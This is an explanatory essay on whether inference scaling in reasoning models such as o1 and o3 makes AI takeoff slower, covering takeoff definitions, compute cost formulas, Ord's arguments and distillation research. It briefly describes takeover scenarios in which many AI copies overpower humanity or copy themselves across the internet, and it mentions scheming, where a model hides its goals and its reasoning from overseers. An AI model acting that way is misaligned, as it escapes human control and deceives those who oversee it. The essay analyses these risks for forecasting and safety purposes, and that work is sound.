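# Whether chain-of-thought scaling implies a slower AI takeoff

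## What takeoff, chain of thought and inference scaling mean

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree widely about how long it would last. Its length matters for safety and for governments because it determines how much time people would have to study and react to human-level systems before much stronger ones exist.

Until late 2024, developers made AI models more capable mainly by using more computation to build them. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model whose answers improve when it first writes out a longer line of reasoning, and other developers soon released similar models. Longer reasoning makes each use of the model more expensive. Some people conclude that the first human-level systems will be expensive to run, so their effect on the world will build up gradually. Others think the high cost will be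 short-lived, or that it will affect the years before takeoff more than takeoff itself. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "slower" means.

### Takeoff, timelines and the word "slow"

In this literature, timelines are estimates of how long it will take until human-level AI first exists. They are separate from takeoff speed. Someone can expect human-level AI within three years and a takeoff that lasts decades, or human-level AI in forty years and a takeoff of a few weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe now hold the first combination, expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at about human level across the board) very soon but expecting it to take very long to transform the real world.

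The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from AGI to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Cotra objects that AGI and superintelligence are both hard to define precisely, and several researchers have looked for something easier to measure. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would involve rapid growth, since doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, whereas an economy that grows at 3% needs more than two decades to double.

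Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, also distinguish how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows. These speeds can differ, and much of the dispute about expensive AI is over the gap between them.

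Most accounts of takeoff rest on a feedback loop. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates it with a programming assistant that does 1% of the work of creating the next AI, so its developer finishes a little sooner. Better assistants might do 5% of the work, then 50%, and an AGI could by definition do all of it. In the fast view that Cotra sketches, full automation of AI research leads to vastly superhuman AI within months. In the slow view, machines must also take over the physical side of AI production, so the loop runs for years, and people outside the AI companies see signs of it earlier. Some sceptics expect no takeoff, only modestly faster research.

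"Slow takeoff" has also often meant a continuous takeoff, in which each system is only somewhat better than the last. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces this usage to Christiano, who happened to expect both continuous progress and longer timelines. It argues that a continuous takeoff may well come sooner. If progress is smooth, people use existing AI to help build better AI, and the help accumulates for years, whereas if progress comes in one sharp jump, hardly anybody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. The post claims this only as a weak expectation on average, which seems about right, since the early help could be small.

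A smooth takeoff can still be fast. A commenter on the post imagines that training superintelligence takes 10³⁴ arithmetic operations and training the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³, about a third as many. Ability would rise smoothly with computation, and timelines would be long because the totals are enormous, but the two milestones might be a year apart. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, separates the two ideas. It treats speed as how quickly AI becomes superintelligent and continuity as a measure of surprise.

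For reasoning models, "slower takeoff" can mean any of three claims. The mildest is that progress will be smoother, with fewer jumps that nobody could have extrapolated from earlier systems. Someone who believes this can still expect the whole takeoff to take only a year.

Another claim concerns the initial impact of the first human-level system, meaning how many copies the developer can run and whether a copy costs less than the worker whose job it could do. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that if developers reach human level by making models reason for longer, there will be fewer copies at first and each will cost more.

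A smaller start does not imply the most ambitious claim, that ability will grow more slowly afterwards. Suppose one developer can run a million copies of its first human-level system and another can run only ten thousand, and both numbers grow tenfold a year. The smaller fleet reaches a million after two years and stays two years behind, but it grows as fast as the larger one. To conclude that compute-heavy reasoning lowers the growth rate, one must also argue that its compute needs slow the research that produces better AI.

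### From tokens to reasoning models

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It generates one token at a time, adding each to the text so far before computing the next. Each token takes one pass through the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, so a 2,000-token answer takes roughly twice as much computation as a 1,000-token answer. Developers set most of these parameters in pre-training, when the model is trained to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. A shorter post-training stage then shapes how it responds to users.

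A model that answers immediately can do only one pass of computation before it writes the first token of its answer. A chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, removes that limit. To calculate 37 × 48, for example, the model can write that 37 × 50 is 1,850, that 37 × 2 is 74, and that the difference is 1,776. The model does more computation with each line it writes, and later lines can build on earlier ones.

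Ordinary language models can do some of this if a user asks for it, but o1's training was new. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a check determines which attempts succeeded, and training makes the kind of text that led to success more likely. Mathematics and programming suit the method because a computer can often do the checking. OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that the model learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when one was failing. The explainer *o1 a technical primer* describes the result as implicit search, because the model explores alternatives in its chain of thought rather than through a separate program. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders have had to reconstruct the method from hints.

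Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to make good use of a long chain of thought. Computation, or "compute", goes into both making a model (training compute) and using it (inference compute). Inference scaling means raising performance by using more inference compute on the same task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, compares choosing between more training compute and more inference compute to an employer's choice between giving staff more years of training and giving them more time for each task.

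### The o1 chart and its logarithmic axis

OpenAI's main evidence for inference scaling was a chart of o1's results on the AIME, a fifteen-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without o1's training, solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem.

The chart's inference panel shows o1's accuracy rising in a nearly straight line with the compute it used while answering. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, but in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord reads the chart as showing accuracy rising from roughly 20% to 80% as inference compute increases by almost exactly two orders of magnitude (a factor of about 100). The neighbouring panel, on compute for reinforcement learning, is part of the argument that progress slows before takeoff begins.

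These figures are read from an unlabelled axis, so they are uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same figures but warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few data points. Other results give the inference figure some support. Ord finds nearly the same climb, for the same hundredfold increase, with Anthropic's first reasoning model on another version of the AIME, and a similar one with several OpenAI models on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. He also says that scores for some combinations of model and test level off below 80% or climb less steeply.

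The axis is logarithmic, which means that equal distances along it stand for equal multiplications of compute. This changes what a straight line means. Write A for accuracy in per cent, x for compute per problem, and x₀ for the compute that gives 20%. A straight line from 20% to 80% over a factor of a hundred is

A = 20 + 30 × log₁₀(x / x₀)

and, solved for compute,

x = x₀ × 10^((A − 20)/30).

The compute required rises exponentially with accuracy, multiplying by about 2.15 for every ten points. Starting from 20% accuracy, reaching 30% takes 2.15 times the starting amount, 50% takes ten times, and 70% takes about 46 times. Reaching 80% takes a hundred times, so the last ten points account for more than half of the total.

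When a chart's cost axis is logarithmic, a straight line represents exponential growth in cost, as Forethought's essay points out. Readers used to the chart of Moore's law, the long rise in the number of transistors on a chip, can easily misread such a line, because the logarithmic axis on that chart is the vertical one, which shows the thing people want more of.

OpenAI's announcement also gives some labelled figures, including a rise in o1's accuracy from 74% to 83% when it attempted each problem 64 times and the most common answer was used. With 1,000 attempts and a trained scoring function to choose among them, accuracy reached 93%. The selection methods differ, so these results do not lie on one curve, but gaining 19 percentage points from a thousandfold increase in attempts is a similar tradeoff.

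Brute force should also produce exponentially rising costs. Ord's essay cites an experiment in which Bradley Brown and colleagues ran language models on the same problems up to thousands of times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With cost on a logarithmic axis, the share of problems solved also rose in a roughly straight line between about 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but the shape of the line is little evidence for that.

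The line cannot continue forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The straight stretch must be the middle of an S-shaped curve, and some methods level off well below 100%. Better methods can shift this curve, steepen it or raise its ceiling. If a new model needs a third of the compute at every level of accuracy, the line moves to the left, which on the o1 slope adds about 14 points at the same compute. Doubling the slope would do far more, because climbing from 20% to 80% would then take ten times the compute instead of a hundred. A higher ceiling would let models solve problems that no amount of extra reasoning had solved before. Telling these changes apart requires comparing models at equal compute. The first ARC-AGI results for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, did not allow that because the two models' compute ranges did not overlap, and o3's highest setting used more than a thousand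 times the compute of o1's lowest.

### Paying once and paying at every use

Ord puts the cost of building a model and the cost of using it into one formula, in the appendix to Forethought's essay on governance:

C ≈ ND + post-training compute + dNI

C is all the compute that goes into the model over its lifetime. N is the number of parameters, D the number of pre-training tokens, d the number of times people use the model (for example, the number of questions they ask it), and I the number of tokens it generates each time. Each training token passes through N parameters, which gives ND. Each answer takes I passes through the same N parameters, and there are d answers, which gives dNI. A larger model therefore takes more compute both to train and to run, while more training data raises only ND and longer reasoning raises only dNI.

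For a model about the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, Ord takes N = 10¹², D = 10¹³ and I = 10³. Pre-training then takes 10¹² × 10¹³ = 10²⁵ units of compute, and one answer takes 10¹² × 10³ = 10¹⁵. Deployment has therefore used more compute than pre-training once the model has answered more than 10¹⁰ (ten billion) questions. A hundred million people asking one question a day would reach that number in a hundred days. Ord adds that commercial frontier models apparently tend to use more compute in deployment than in training.

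The formula leaves out constant factors. A common rule of thumb counts about six operations per parameter for each training token and two for each generated token, which would move the crossing point to thirty billion questions. Answer length matters much more. N cancels out, so the crossing point is D/I, and a model that writes a hundred times more tokens per answer reaches it after a hundred million questions.

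Whether longer reasoning is a cheap or an expensive way to improve a model thus depends on how much people use it. Developers usually scale up pre-training by raising N and D by the same factor, so ten times more pre-training compute means about 3.2 times more parameters, and every later answer costs 3.2 times more as well. With Ord's numbers, and with post-training left out, total lifetime compute changes as follows:

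| Questions over the model's lifetime | Ten times more pre-training compute | Ten times more tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | total rises 9.4 times | total rises 1.8 times |
| 10¹¹ | total rises 3.8 times | total rises 9.2 times |

Someone with a single important question could let the model write trillions of tokens before the cost approached that of training, but a company serving the public cannot do that for every user.

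Dividing the formula by d gives the compute needed per answer, which is NI plus a share of the training compute, ND/d. At a billion questions, that share is ten times the compute used to generate the answer, and at a hundred billion it is a tenth. More customers can shrink the share almost to nothing, but they don't change NI. Ord estimates that the first reasoning models took only about 1% more compute to train than the models they were built on, while most of their headline results needed around thirty times more inference compute. The extra training is done once, but the extra inference is needed for every task, so higher sales volume cannot make up for it. Epoch AI accepts this point about volume but disputes how long the burden lasts, since the price of reaching a given level of ability falls from year to year. When a developer first reaches human level through long reasoning, though,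 it still needs NI of compute for every task, however much it has already spent on training.

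## The case that longer reasoning makes takeoff slower

In September 2024, less than three weeks after OpenAI announced o1, a contributor to the forum LessWrong argued that models which cost more to run should make takeoff slower. The contributor thought that no news had mattered more for AI alignment since GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. The argument takes only a few paragraphs and leaves some steps implicit. Filled in, it goes roughly like this:

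1. Before o1, developers paid mainly for training, and a single use of the finished model was very cheap by comparison. The chips that trained the first human-level AI could therefore have run millions of copies of it as soon as training ended.
2. o1 showed that developers can also improve a model's answers by spending more compute each time they use it.
3. Developers who want the most capable system will spend heavily on both, so the first human-level AI will cost billions of dollars to train and millions to run.
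4. At that price only a few copies can run at first, and most people will have to wait until they can afford one.
5. Researchers can use the wait to test, evaluate and improve the system.

The author also expected long reasoning to bring human-level AI sooner. When a reader asked whether the title should have used the word "smoother", the author replied that "slow takeoff" historically meant AI passing from below human ability to above it over months or years, rather than hours or days.

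### Why one training run could supply millions of workers

The LessWrong author says that before GPT-3, people expected human-level AI to improve itself explosively, and some imagined it copying itself across the internet. GPT-3 made the copying seem far-fetched, because the first human-level AI would probably need a large company's supercomputer. But after training, the company could use that same supercomputer to run the model.

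Generating a token takes about a third as much computation as training on one, so a cluster that has trained a model of any size on D tokens can generate about 3D tokens with it in the same amount of time. On Ord's figures, that is enough for a model like GPT-4 to produce thirty billion answers. The real number would be lower, because chips usually do less useful work per second when generating text than when training.

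Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it, according to Forethought's essay on governance. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the writer Holden Karnofsky supposed that the computing power used to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Such copies might overpower humanity through numbers, speed and coordination, even if none were much cleverer than a person.

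People sometimes call this risk a deployment overhang, meaning that once a developer has paid to train a model, it can run the model on a huge scale almost immediately. The overhang depends on the cost of each use, so it can exist even when total spending on deployment is large.

This part of the argument describes the sudden start to takeoff that compute-intensive reasoning would have to prevent. It does not support any of the three claims about slower takeoff.

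### Reaching human level early, at a high price

The LessWrong author doubted that developers would spend a billion dollars on training a system and another billion on running it, but expected them to be willing to spend a substantial fraction of the training budget on running it. However, "millions to run" is vague unless we know how much work the money buys. A system that costs a million dollars a year is a bargain if it does the work of fifty engineers, but hardly anybody will want it if it does the work of one.

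A better reason to expect the first human-level system to be expensive is that its developer needs to run it only a few times to show that it can do some job as well as a person. The developer can pay far more for each of those runs than a customer would. If more reasoning makes a model more capable, the model will reach human level first at its most expensive setting, and cheaper settings or cheaper models will reach it later.

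Suppose that without long reasoning a developer would produce a cheap human-level system six years from now. With long reasoning, it produces an expensive one in four years, and the cheap one still arrives in six. Takeoff, counted from the first human-level system, is two years longer, but only because it started two years earlier. Superintelligence arrives no later, though researchers gain two years to study a human-level system before such systems are everywhere.

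This is also why one reader of a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum preferred to call the result a more gradual takeoff. Extra reasoning lets people use a given level of AI ability earlier than they otherwise could. This supports two of the three claims about slower takeoff, that progress will be smoother and that the initial impact will be smaller. The LessWrong author also argued that progress would be smoother because extra inference on today's model can preview what the next one will do. If that works, a new training run should produce fewer surprises.

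The period of study matters because the author considered the day when everyone has a human-level system on their phone far more dangerous than the arrival of the first such system. Testing the expensive version first seems clearly useful, though how useful depends on whether the developer tests it seriously and lets outsiders test it too. A developer could also spend those two years using the system to build its successor.

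### Ord's argument about copies and wages

In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that if a developer uses 100 times as much inference compute to reach a given level of ability, it can run only 1% as many copies of the model. On the day of release, the model can therefore do only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model that got its ability from pre-training.

The 1% figure is probably a little too low by the essay's cost formula, because extra pre-training would also increase the compute needed to run the comparison model. The essay suggests that one order of magnitude of inference is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. Two orders of inference would then be worth 1.4 orders of pre-training, which would normally come with about five times as many parameters. The pre-trained model would therefore use five times as much compute per token, and the model that reasons a hundred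 times longer could do about 5% as many tasks as it on the same chips. That twentyfold reduction is still large enough for Ord's argument.

Ord (2025) adds in a revised version of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that it may be better to think of the AI systems as slower rather than fewer. Amodei estimates that AI systems currently work at ten to a hundred times human speed. If they reach human-level ability through very long reasoning, they may work more slowly than people. Whether the systems are slower or fewer, the developer loses the same amount of AI work per day, which Ord measures in the days humans would need to do it.

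The other half of Ord's argument is about price. If the first human-level systems had come from pre-training alone, he would have expected them to cost much less than human labour. Their owners could then have spent the large profits on chips to run more copies. But each tenfold increase in inference can raise the cost of use by up to ten times. A human-level system may even initially cost more than the people who could do the same work. Safety researchers could then study it, and its developer could demonstrate it to political leaders, before it transformed society.

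"Human-level" is a rough label, because AI is already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. Ord suggests asking, for each job, whether the first system to do it better than people costs more or less than their wages. The expensive period may come at different times for different jobs. AI might already be cheaper than people at checking contracts while it was still too expensive for designing chips, and this staggering would itself make the overall impact more gradual.

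A developer with too few chips that can do only 1% as many tasks should still have more than 1% of the impact, because it will reserve long reasoning for its most valuable problems. Users can choose how much reasoning to buy for each task. Ord gives the example of using a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and only the normal amount on a question that calls for intuition. It is hard to say how much impact the developer would keep, since that depends on how much the problems differ in value.

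High running costs would also limit what other people could do with the model. Someone who stole its parameters would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost at any large scale. A model published for anyone to download would likewise spread less widely if each user had to supply a lot of compute. Ord makes an exception for misuse that requires only a few tasks, such as obtaining information needed for a chemical or biological weapon. Someone with that aim can afford a lot of reasoning per question, and the extra reasoning could make more models capable enough to be dangerous. A few users could therefore do serious harm even if the model's initial impact on the economy is smaller.

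In all these predictions, Ord assumes that most of the extra inference goes into deployment. He considers its use in training better models separately, and his conclusions there are much less reassuring.

### An illustrative fleet of 100,000 chips

A simple example shows how much longer reasoning changes what a developer can do. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any actual company. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and a human-level model that takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The fleet generates

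(10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) / (4 × 10¹¹) = 10⁸ tokens a second.

If each copy of the model writes 100 tokens a second, the fleet can run a million copies at once. The developer can use a hundred times more tokens per task by letting each copy reason for longer in a single chain, or by having many copies attempt the task in parallel and choosing the best answer.

| Method | Time per task | Tasks under way at once | Tasks finished per second |
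|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of 10⁴ tokens | 100 seconds | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| One chain of 10⁶ tokens | 2 hours 47 minutes | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 100 parallel chains of 10⁴ tokens | 100 seconds | 10,000 | 100 |

With a single longer chain, the developer still has a million streams, but each takes a hundred times longer to finish. With parallel attempts, each task occupies a hundred streams, so the developer can work on only 10,000 tasks at a time but gets each answer quickly. (The table leaves out the small amount of computation needed to choose among the attempts, and the extra memory that long chains need, which would reduce the number of streams somewhat.) The number of tasks finished per second is the same in both cases, so "fewer copies" and "slower copies" describe the same loss of capacity. However, if each step of a project depends on the result of the one before, slow answers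 delay the whole project even when a million copies are available.

If each task would take a skilled person an eight-hour day, then at 10⁴ tokens per task the fleet does the daily work of 864 million people. At 10⁶ tokens per task, it does the work of about 8.6 million. That is 1% of the original output, as Ord says, but still an enormous workforce to appear all at once. Whether a hundredfold reduction makes the start of takeoff manageable depends on how large the workforce would otherwise have been, which the ratio alone doesn't tell us.

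On the same fleet, a model would have to use about 360 million tokens to do one person-day of work before the chips alone cost as much as the person. If each chip costs $4 an hour, the whole fleet costs $400,000 an hour and generates 360 billion tokens in that time, or about $1.11 per million tokens. A person paid $50 an hour would earn $400 for a day's work that costs the model $1.11 if it uses 10⁶ tokens. At 360 million tokens per task, the entire fleet would do the work of only 24,000 people. A single chain would need about six weeks to finish each task, so the developer would have to split the task among many copies to get an answer in reasonable time.

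A larger model would reach the same price with fewer tokens, and customers pay more than the cost of the chips. Even so, a hundred times more reasoning does not necessarily make AI more expensive than people. Ord's expensive period requires a model that is already fairly expensive at the start, or one that needs far more than a hundredfold increase in reasoning. If that period does occur, its initial impact on the wider economy will be small, because 24,000 workers are a very small share of a national labour force.

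### From a smaller start to slower growth

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, whose most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle. Soon afterwards, another LessWrong contributor used that price to reconsider Karnofsky's scenario. The contributor estimated that frontier models would cost about a thousand times more to deploy than people had expected, cutting the number of copies from several hundred million to several hundred thousand. The contributor therefore considered an uprising of cheap human-level AIs much less likely, but became slightly more worried about a single system far cleverer than any person.

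The o3 figure shows that a developer will test what a model can do at a price few customers would pay. It is weaker evidence about the first human-level system because it comes from one setting on one set of puzzles, and because the price of a given level of performance has been falling quickly. The estimate also covers only the initial size of the workforce, not how fast AI improves afterwards.

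According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, longer reasoning could slow takeoff "somewhat", because a developer that might have run the equivalent of millions of top researchers at once may be able to run only tens or hundreds of thousands. "Somewhat" seems right. Even ten thousand additional top researchers would be a large increase for any AI company, so the reduction slows research only if the missing researchers would have added much. A developer can also reserve its chips for AI research and make its customers wait, so that the public sees a small initial impact while research inside the company continues at nearly full speed.

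Ord's point about profits is another reason to expect slower growth. If a human-level system costs less than the workers it replaces, its owner can keep reinvesting the difference in more copies. If it costs more, the owner can't do this until the price falls below wages. That would slow expansion while the systems are expensive, but investors can pay for chips before the systems earn a profit, as they have done so far. Once the price has fallen far enough, reinvestment can begin as it would have if AI had been cheap from the start.

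Zoellner, in *All of Logan Zoellner's Comments + Replies*, makes an older argument for slow takeoff that does not depend on running costs. It relies on Amdahl's law, the principle that when only part of a process becomes faster, the slow part limits the whole. If people do a fifth of the work in AI research and machines do the rest instantly, research can go at most five times as fast as before. Because people are slower than machines, Zoellner takes AI that helps people do AI research as evidence for a slow, or at least moderate, takeoff.

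The cost of running AI could prolong this human bottleneck. As long as a person is cheaper than an AI for some part of the research, a developer has a reason to leave it to the person, even if the AI could do it faster. This is probably the best argument that expensive reasoning lowers the growth rate itself, but it requires the developer to care more about saving money than about speed. A company racing its competitors to build the next model may well pay more for the AI's speed.

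## The case that takeoff stays fast or becomes faster

Critics of the cost argument mostly accept that long reasoning is expensive at first, but they doubt that it will stay expensive or that the expense would slow a developer whose main aim is to build better AI. Much of this criticism comes from short forum comments written within months of o1's release. The most detailed criticism starts from a program that plays Go.

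### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

In 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned:

1. A neural network looks at a position and immediately gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its parameters are random at first, so its guesses are useless.
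2. Before each move, the program searches ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations guided by the network, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and arrives at new probabilities that usually favour much stronger moves.
3. The program plays many games this way, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's probabilities and the winner of each game.
4. The improved network guides a better search, which supplies better training data, and the cycle repeats.

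Training minimises the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v the result the network predicted, π the search's move probabilities and p the network's own. The first two terms shrink as the network's guesses approach the results and the search's probabilities. The last keeps the parameters, θ, small. In Forethought's essay on governance, Ord calls the search "amplification" and the training "distillation", which means training a model to give directly, or more cheaply, the answers that a costlier process produced.

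DeepMind ran the process twice. In the first run, AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol after months of training. After three days it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using four of Google's AI chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48. The second run used a larger network and lasted 40 days. DeepMind then compared several programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

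| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The network played at roughly the level of a human professional without looking ahead. It had learned from computation-heavy search to play well with little computation. People who expect a fast takeoff hope or fear that language models will learn from long reasoning in the same way.

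Distillation made professional-level play possible with little compute, but superhuman play still required search. After 40 days of distillation, search still added 2,130 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program and about one in fifty against AlphaGo Lee. Search did not require much compute, though, since even the full program ran on four chips.

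### The same loop for language models

Ord describes how a developer might do this with a language model. The developer would have a model such as GPT-4o reason at length, as o1 does, then train a second model to produce the same final answers without the reasoning. It would then repeat the process with the second model. Each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run. If the loop worked, the developer would get a more capable model that cost no more to run per answer.

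Some people thought OpenAI was already doing something similar. In January 2025, a comment under the forum post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argued that much of the purpose of a model like o1 was to generate training data for the next model. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the passage and credits it to the pseudonymous writer Gwern. In Gwern's account, every problem o1 solves can help train o3. If o1 reaches the right answer after many dead ends, OpenAI can remove the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. Another forum post, *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, suggested that AI-generated text might eventually replace most of the slow and costly human labelling in post-training.

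Ord lists several ways the loop could fail. It might level off quickly, take too long per round, need too many rounds, or require years of engineering. Each distilled model might also need many more parameters than the last, which would offset the compute saved by writing fewer tokens. A model that writes a tenth as many tokens but has ten times as many parameters takes no less compute to run.

Checking the answers is another difficulty, because most tasks have no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine the winner of every game. One commenter pointed out that a computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving. Gwern also acknowledged that o1-style training might be a trick that raised benchmark scores once, after which progress would return to normal.

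### What happens when researchers distil reasoning

Some distillation reduces the compute needed for reasoning without shortening the chain of thought. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained small models on the output of its reasoning model R1, and *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that these models learned to write long chains of thought. They need less compute because they have fewer parameters. *Thinking Slow, Fast* (2025) describes distilling Llama models into designs that generate text faster. At most time limits, the new models were more accurate on mathematics than Llama models of the same size, though the Llama models did better when they had more time.

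It is harder to make a model absorb the reasoning so that it no longer has to write it out. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, tried this with two copies of the same small model. The teacher saw a question and some or all of the reasoning it had written earlier. The student saw only the question and wrote an answer, and training moved its prediction for each token towards the teacher's. The student thus learned to continue as if it had already done the missing reasoning. With a model of four billion parameters, the average results were:

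| Model | School mathematics | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|
| Original, long reasoning turned off | 86%, 260 tokens | 29%, 1,500 tokens |
| Original, long reasoning turned on | 94%, 2,300 tokens | 92%, 6,000 tokens |
| Student trained to skip all the reasoning | 92%, about 290 tokens | 12%, 70 tokens |

The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks, because the original model already solved 86% of the problems without long reasoning. In graph colouring, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match, the student did worse than the untrained model when it had to skip all of the reasoning. Students that skipped 30% to 70% of it beat the teacher by four or five percentage points while using half to two thirds as many tokens. On the AIME, the students trained on school mathematics saved far fewer tokens. The teacher used only about 1.3 times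 as many tokens as the student that came close to its accuracy.

Kalwar and colleagues also trained the model on the correct colourings. It then solved 89% of new graphs like those in its training, using only 68 tokens each, but 11% of graphs that needed six colours instead of three or four. It scored zero on school mathematics. The model could learn to do nearly all the reasoning for one narrow kind of problem without writing it out, but this was of little use on other problems.

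In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found a similar tradeoff in small networks that tracked the state of a simple machine, such as a counter that returns to zero after reaching a fixed number. The networks first learned to write down every intermediate state. As training then removed these steps one by one, accuracy fell on inputs unlike those in training. Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that, for one mathematical task, a simplified network can learn the steps and then absorb them, even though learning the task directly from the answers is computationally hard. This supports one part of the loop, since compute-intensive reasoning can teach a model something that answers alone would not.

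Absorption may have limits. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning, concludes that the extra passes a model makes while writing a chain of thought allow computations that one pass cannot perform. But shorter reasoning can still be more accurate. In *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026), two models trained by self-distillation gave answers with median lengths of 185 and 474 tokens, compared with 1,306 for a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The 474-token model was the most accurate of the three.

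All these experiments used fairly small models or narrow tasks, and the leading companies publish little about their own methods. Evidence about their models comes from *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. When models must answer without a chain of thought, their horizon doubles about once a year. An earlier study that allowed reasoning found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks. The two studies used different tasks, so the exact gap is uncertain, but Redwood Research attributes most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

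Once a model acquires an ability through long reasoning, developers seem able to reduce the compute that ability requires. But so far, models have gained new abilities from writing out their reasoning faster than they have learned to manage without it. This suggests that the first human-level system would still be followed by a period when such systems take a lot of compute to run, though distillation would shorten that period, perhaps by a lot.

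Success would also harm safety, because researchers would have less text to check if a model learned to reason without writing out its steps. Redwood Research considers this ability a key risk factor for scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own goals while hiding them from people.

### Thinking 300 times faster than a person

One commenter on the original LessWrong argument replied that expensive AI could still be very fast. A large model generates about 100 tokens a second and can run 24 hours a day, producing 8.64 million tokens. If a person thinks at one token a second for eight hours a day, the model produces 300 times as many tokens as the person's 28,800. The commenter concluded that a model able to solve a difficult problem at all would probably solve it sooner than a person, so human-level AI would be likely to speed up AI research.

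Tokens are a crude measure of human thought, and the factor of 300 applies only if the model and the person need the same number of them. A model that needs 300 times more tokens than the person has lost its whole advantage in calendar time. One chain of a given length would take:

| Tokens in the chain | Model at 100 tokens a second | Person at 28,800 tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 2.8 hours | 35 working days |
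| 10⁹ | 116 days | 95 years, with no days off |

A model that needs a million tokens for a task that takes a person one day still finishes the same day. If it needs a billion tokens and cannot split them among parallel chains, it takes nearly four months. In this way, AI might start out slower than people, as Ord suggests.

The commenter doubted that such long chains would be useful. If one person can solve a problem in a month and another has failed to solve it in twenty years, the commenter argued, the second is unlikely to succeed in forty. Models should similarly stop benefiting from extra reasoning before the time it takes cancels out their speed advantage. The LessWrong author answered that twenty and forty years are too close together to test logarithmic returns, and that nobody has spent thousands of years on one problem.

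Neither side had evidence from chains of that length. If the commenter is right, the argument for slower takeoff is also somewhat weaker. Developers could not reach human level just by paying for enormous amounts of reasoning, so the first human-level system would need to succeed with chains of moderate length, which would make it less expensive than the argument assumes. If the commenter is wrong, the first human-level system might take months over work that a person finishes in days, so speed is a poor reason to expect fast takeoff.

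### An expensive system that finds a cheaper design

Another commenter imagined a developer using a very expensive reasoning model to discover a new kind of AI several orders of magnitude more efficient. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not require much energy. In the illustrative fleet, when AI costs as much as human labour, about four chips do the work of one person. At 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of the data centre's power, they use around 6,000 watts, 300 times as much as the brain. The more expensive the first human-level system is, the more room there must be for improvement.

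The LessWrong author thought it equally plausible that transformers, the design behind today's language models, were already about as good as possible at turning compute into performance, so that further design improvements would give only a constant-factor gain. Another commenter objected that a constant factor of 100 would be huge when everything else has logarithmic returns. On the o1 chart, a design that did the same reasoning with a hundredth of the compute would raise accuracy from 20% to 80% without using more compute. In the fleet example, it would increase the workforce from 8.6 million to 864 million as soon as the developer installed the new model. Such a jump would make progress less smooth, and existing scaling trends would not have predicted it.

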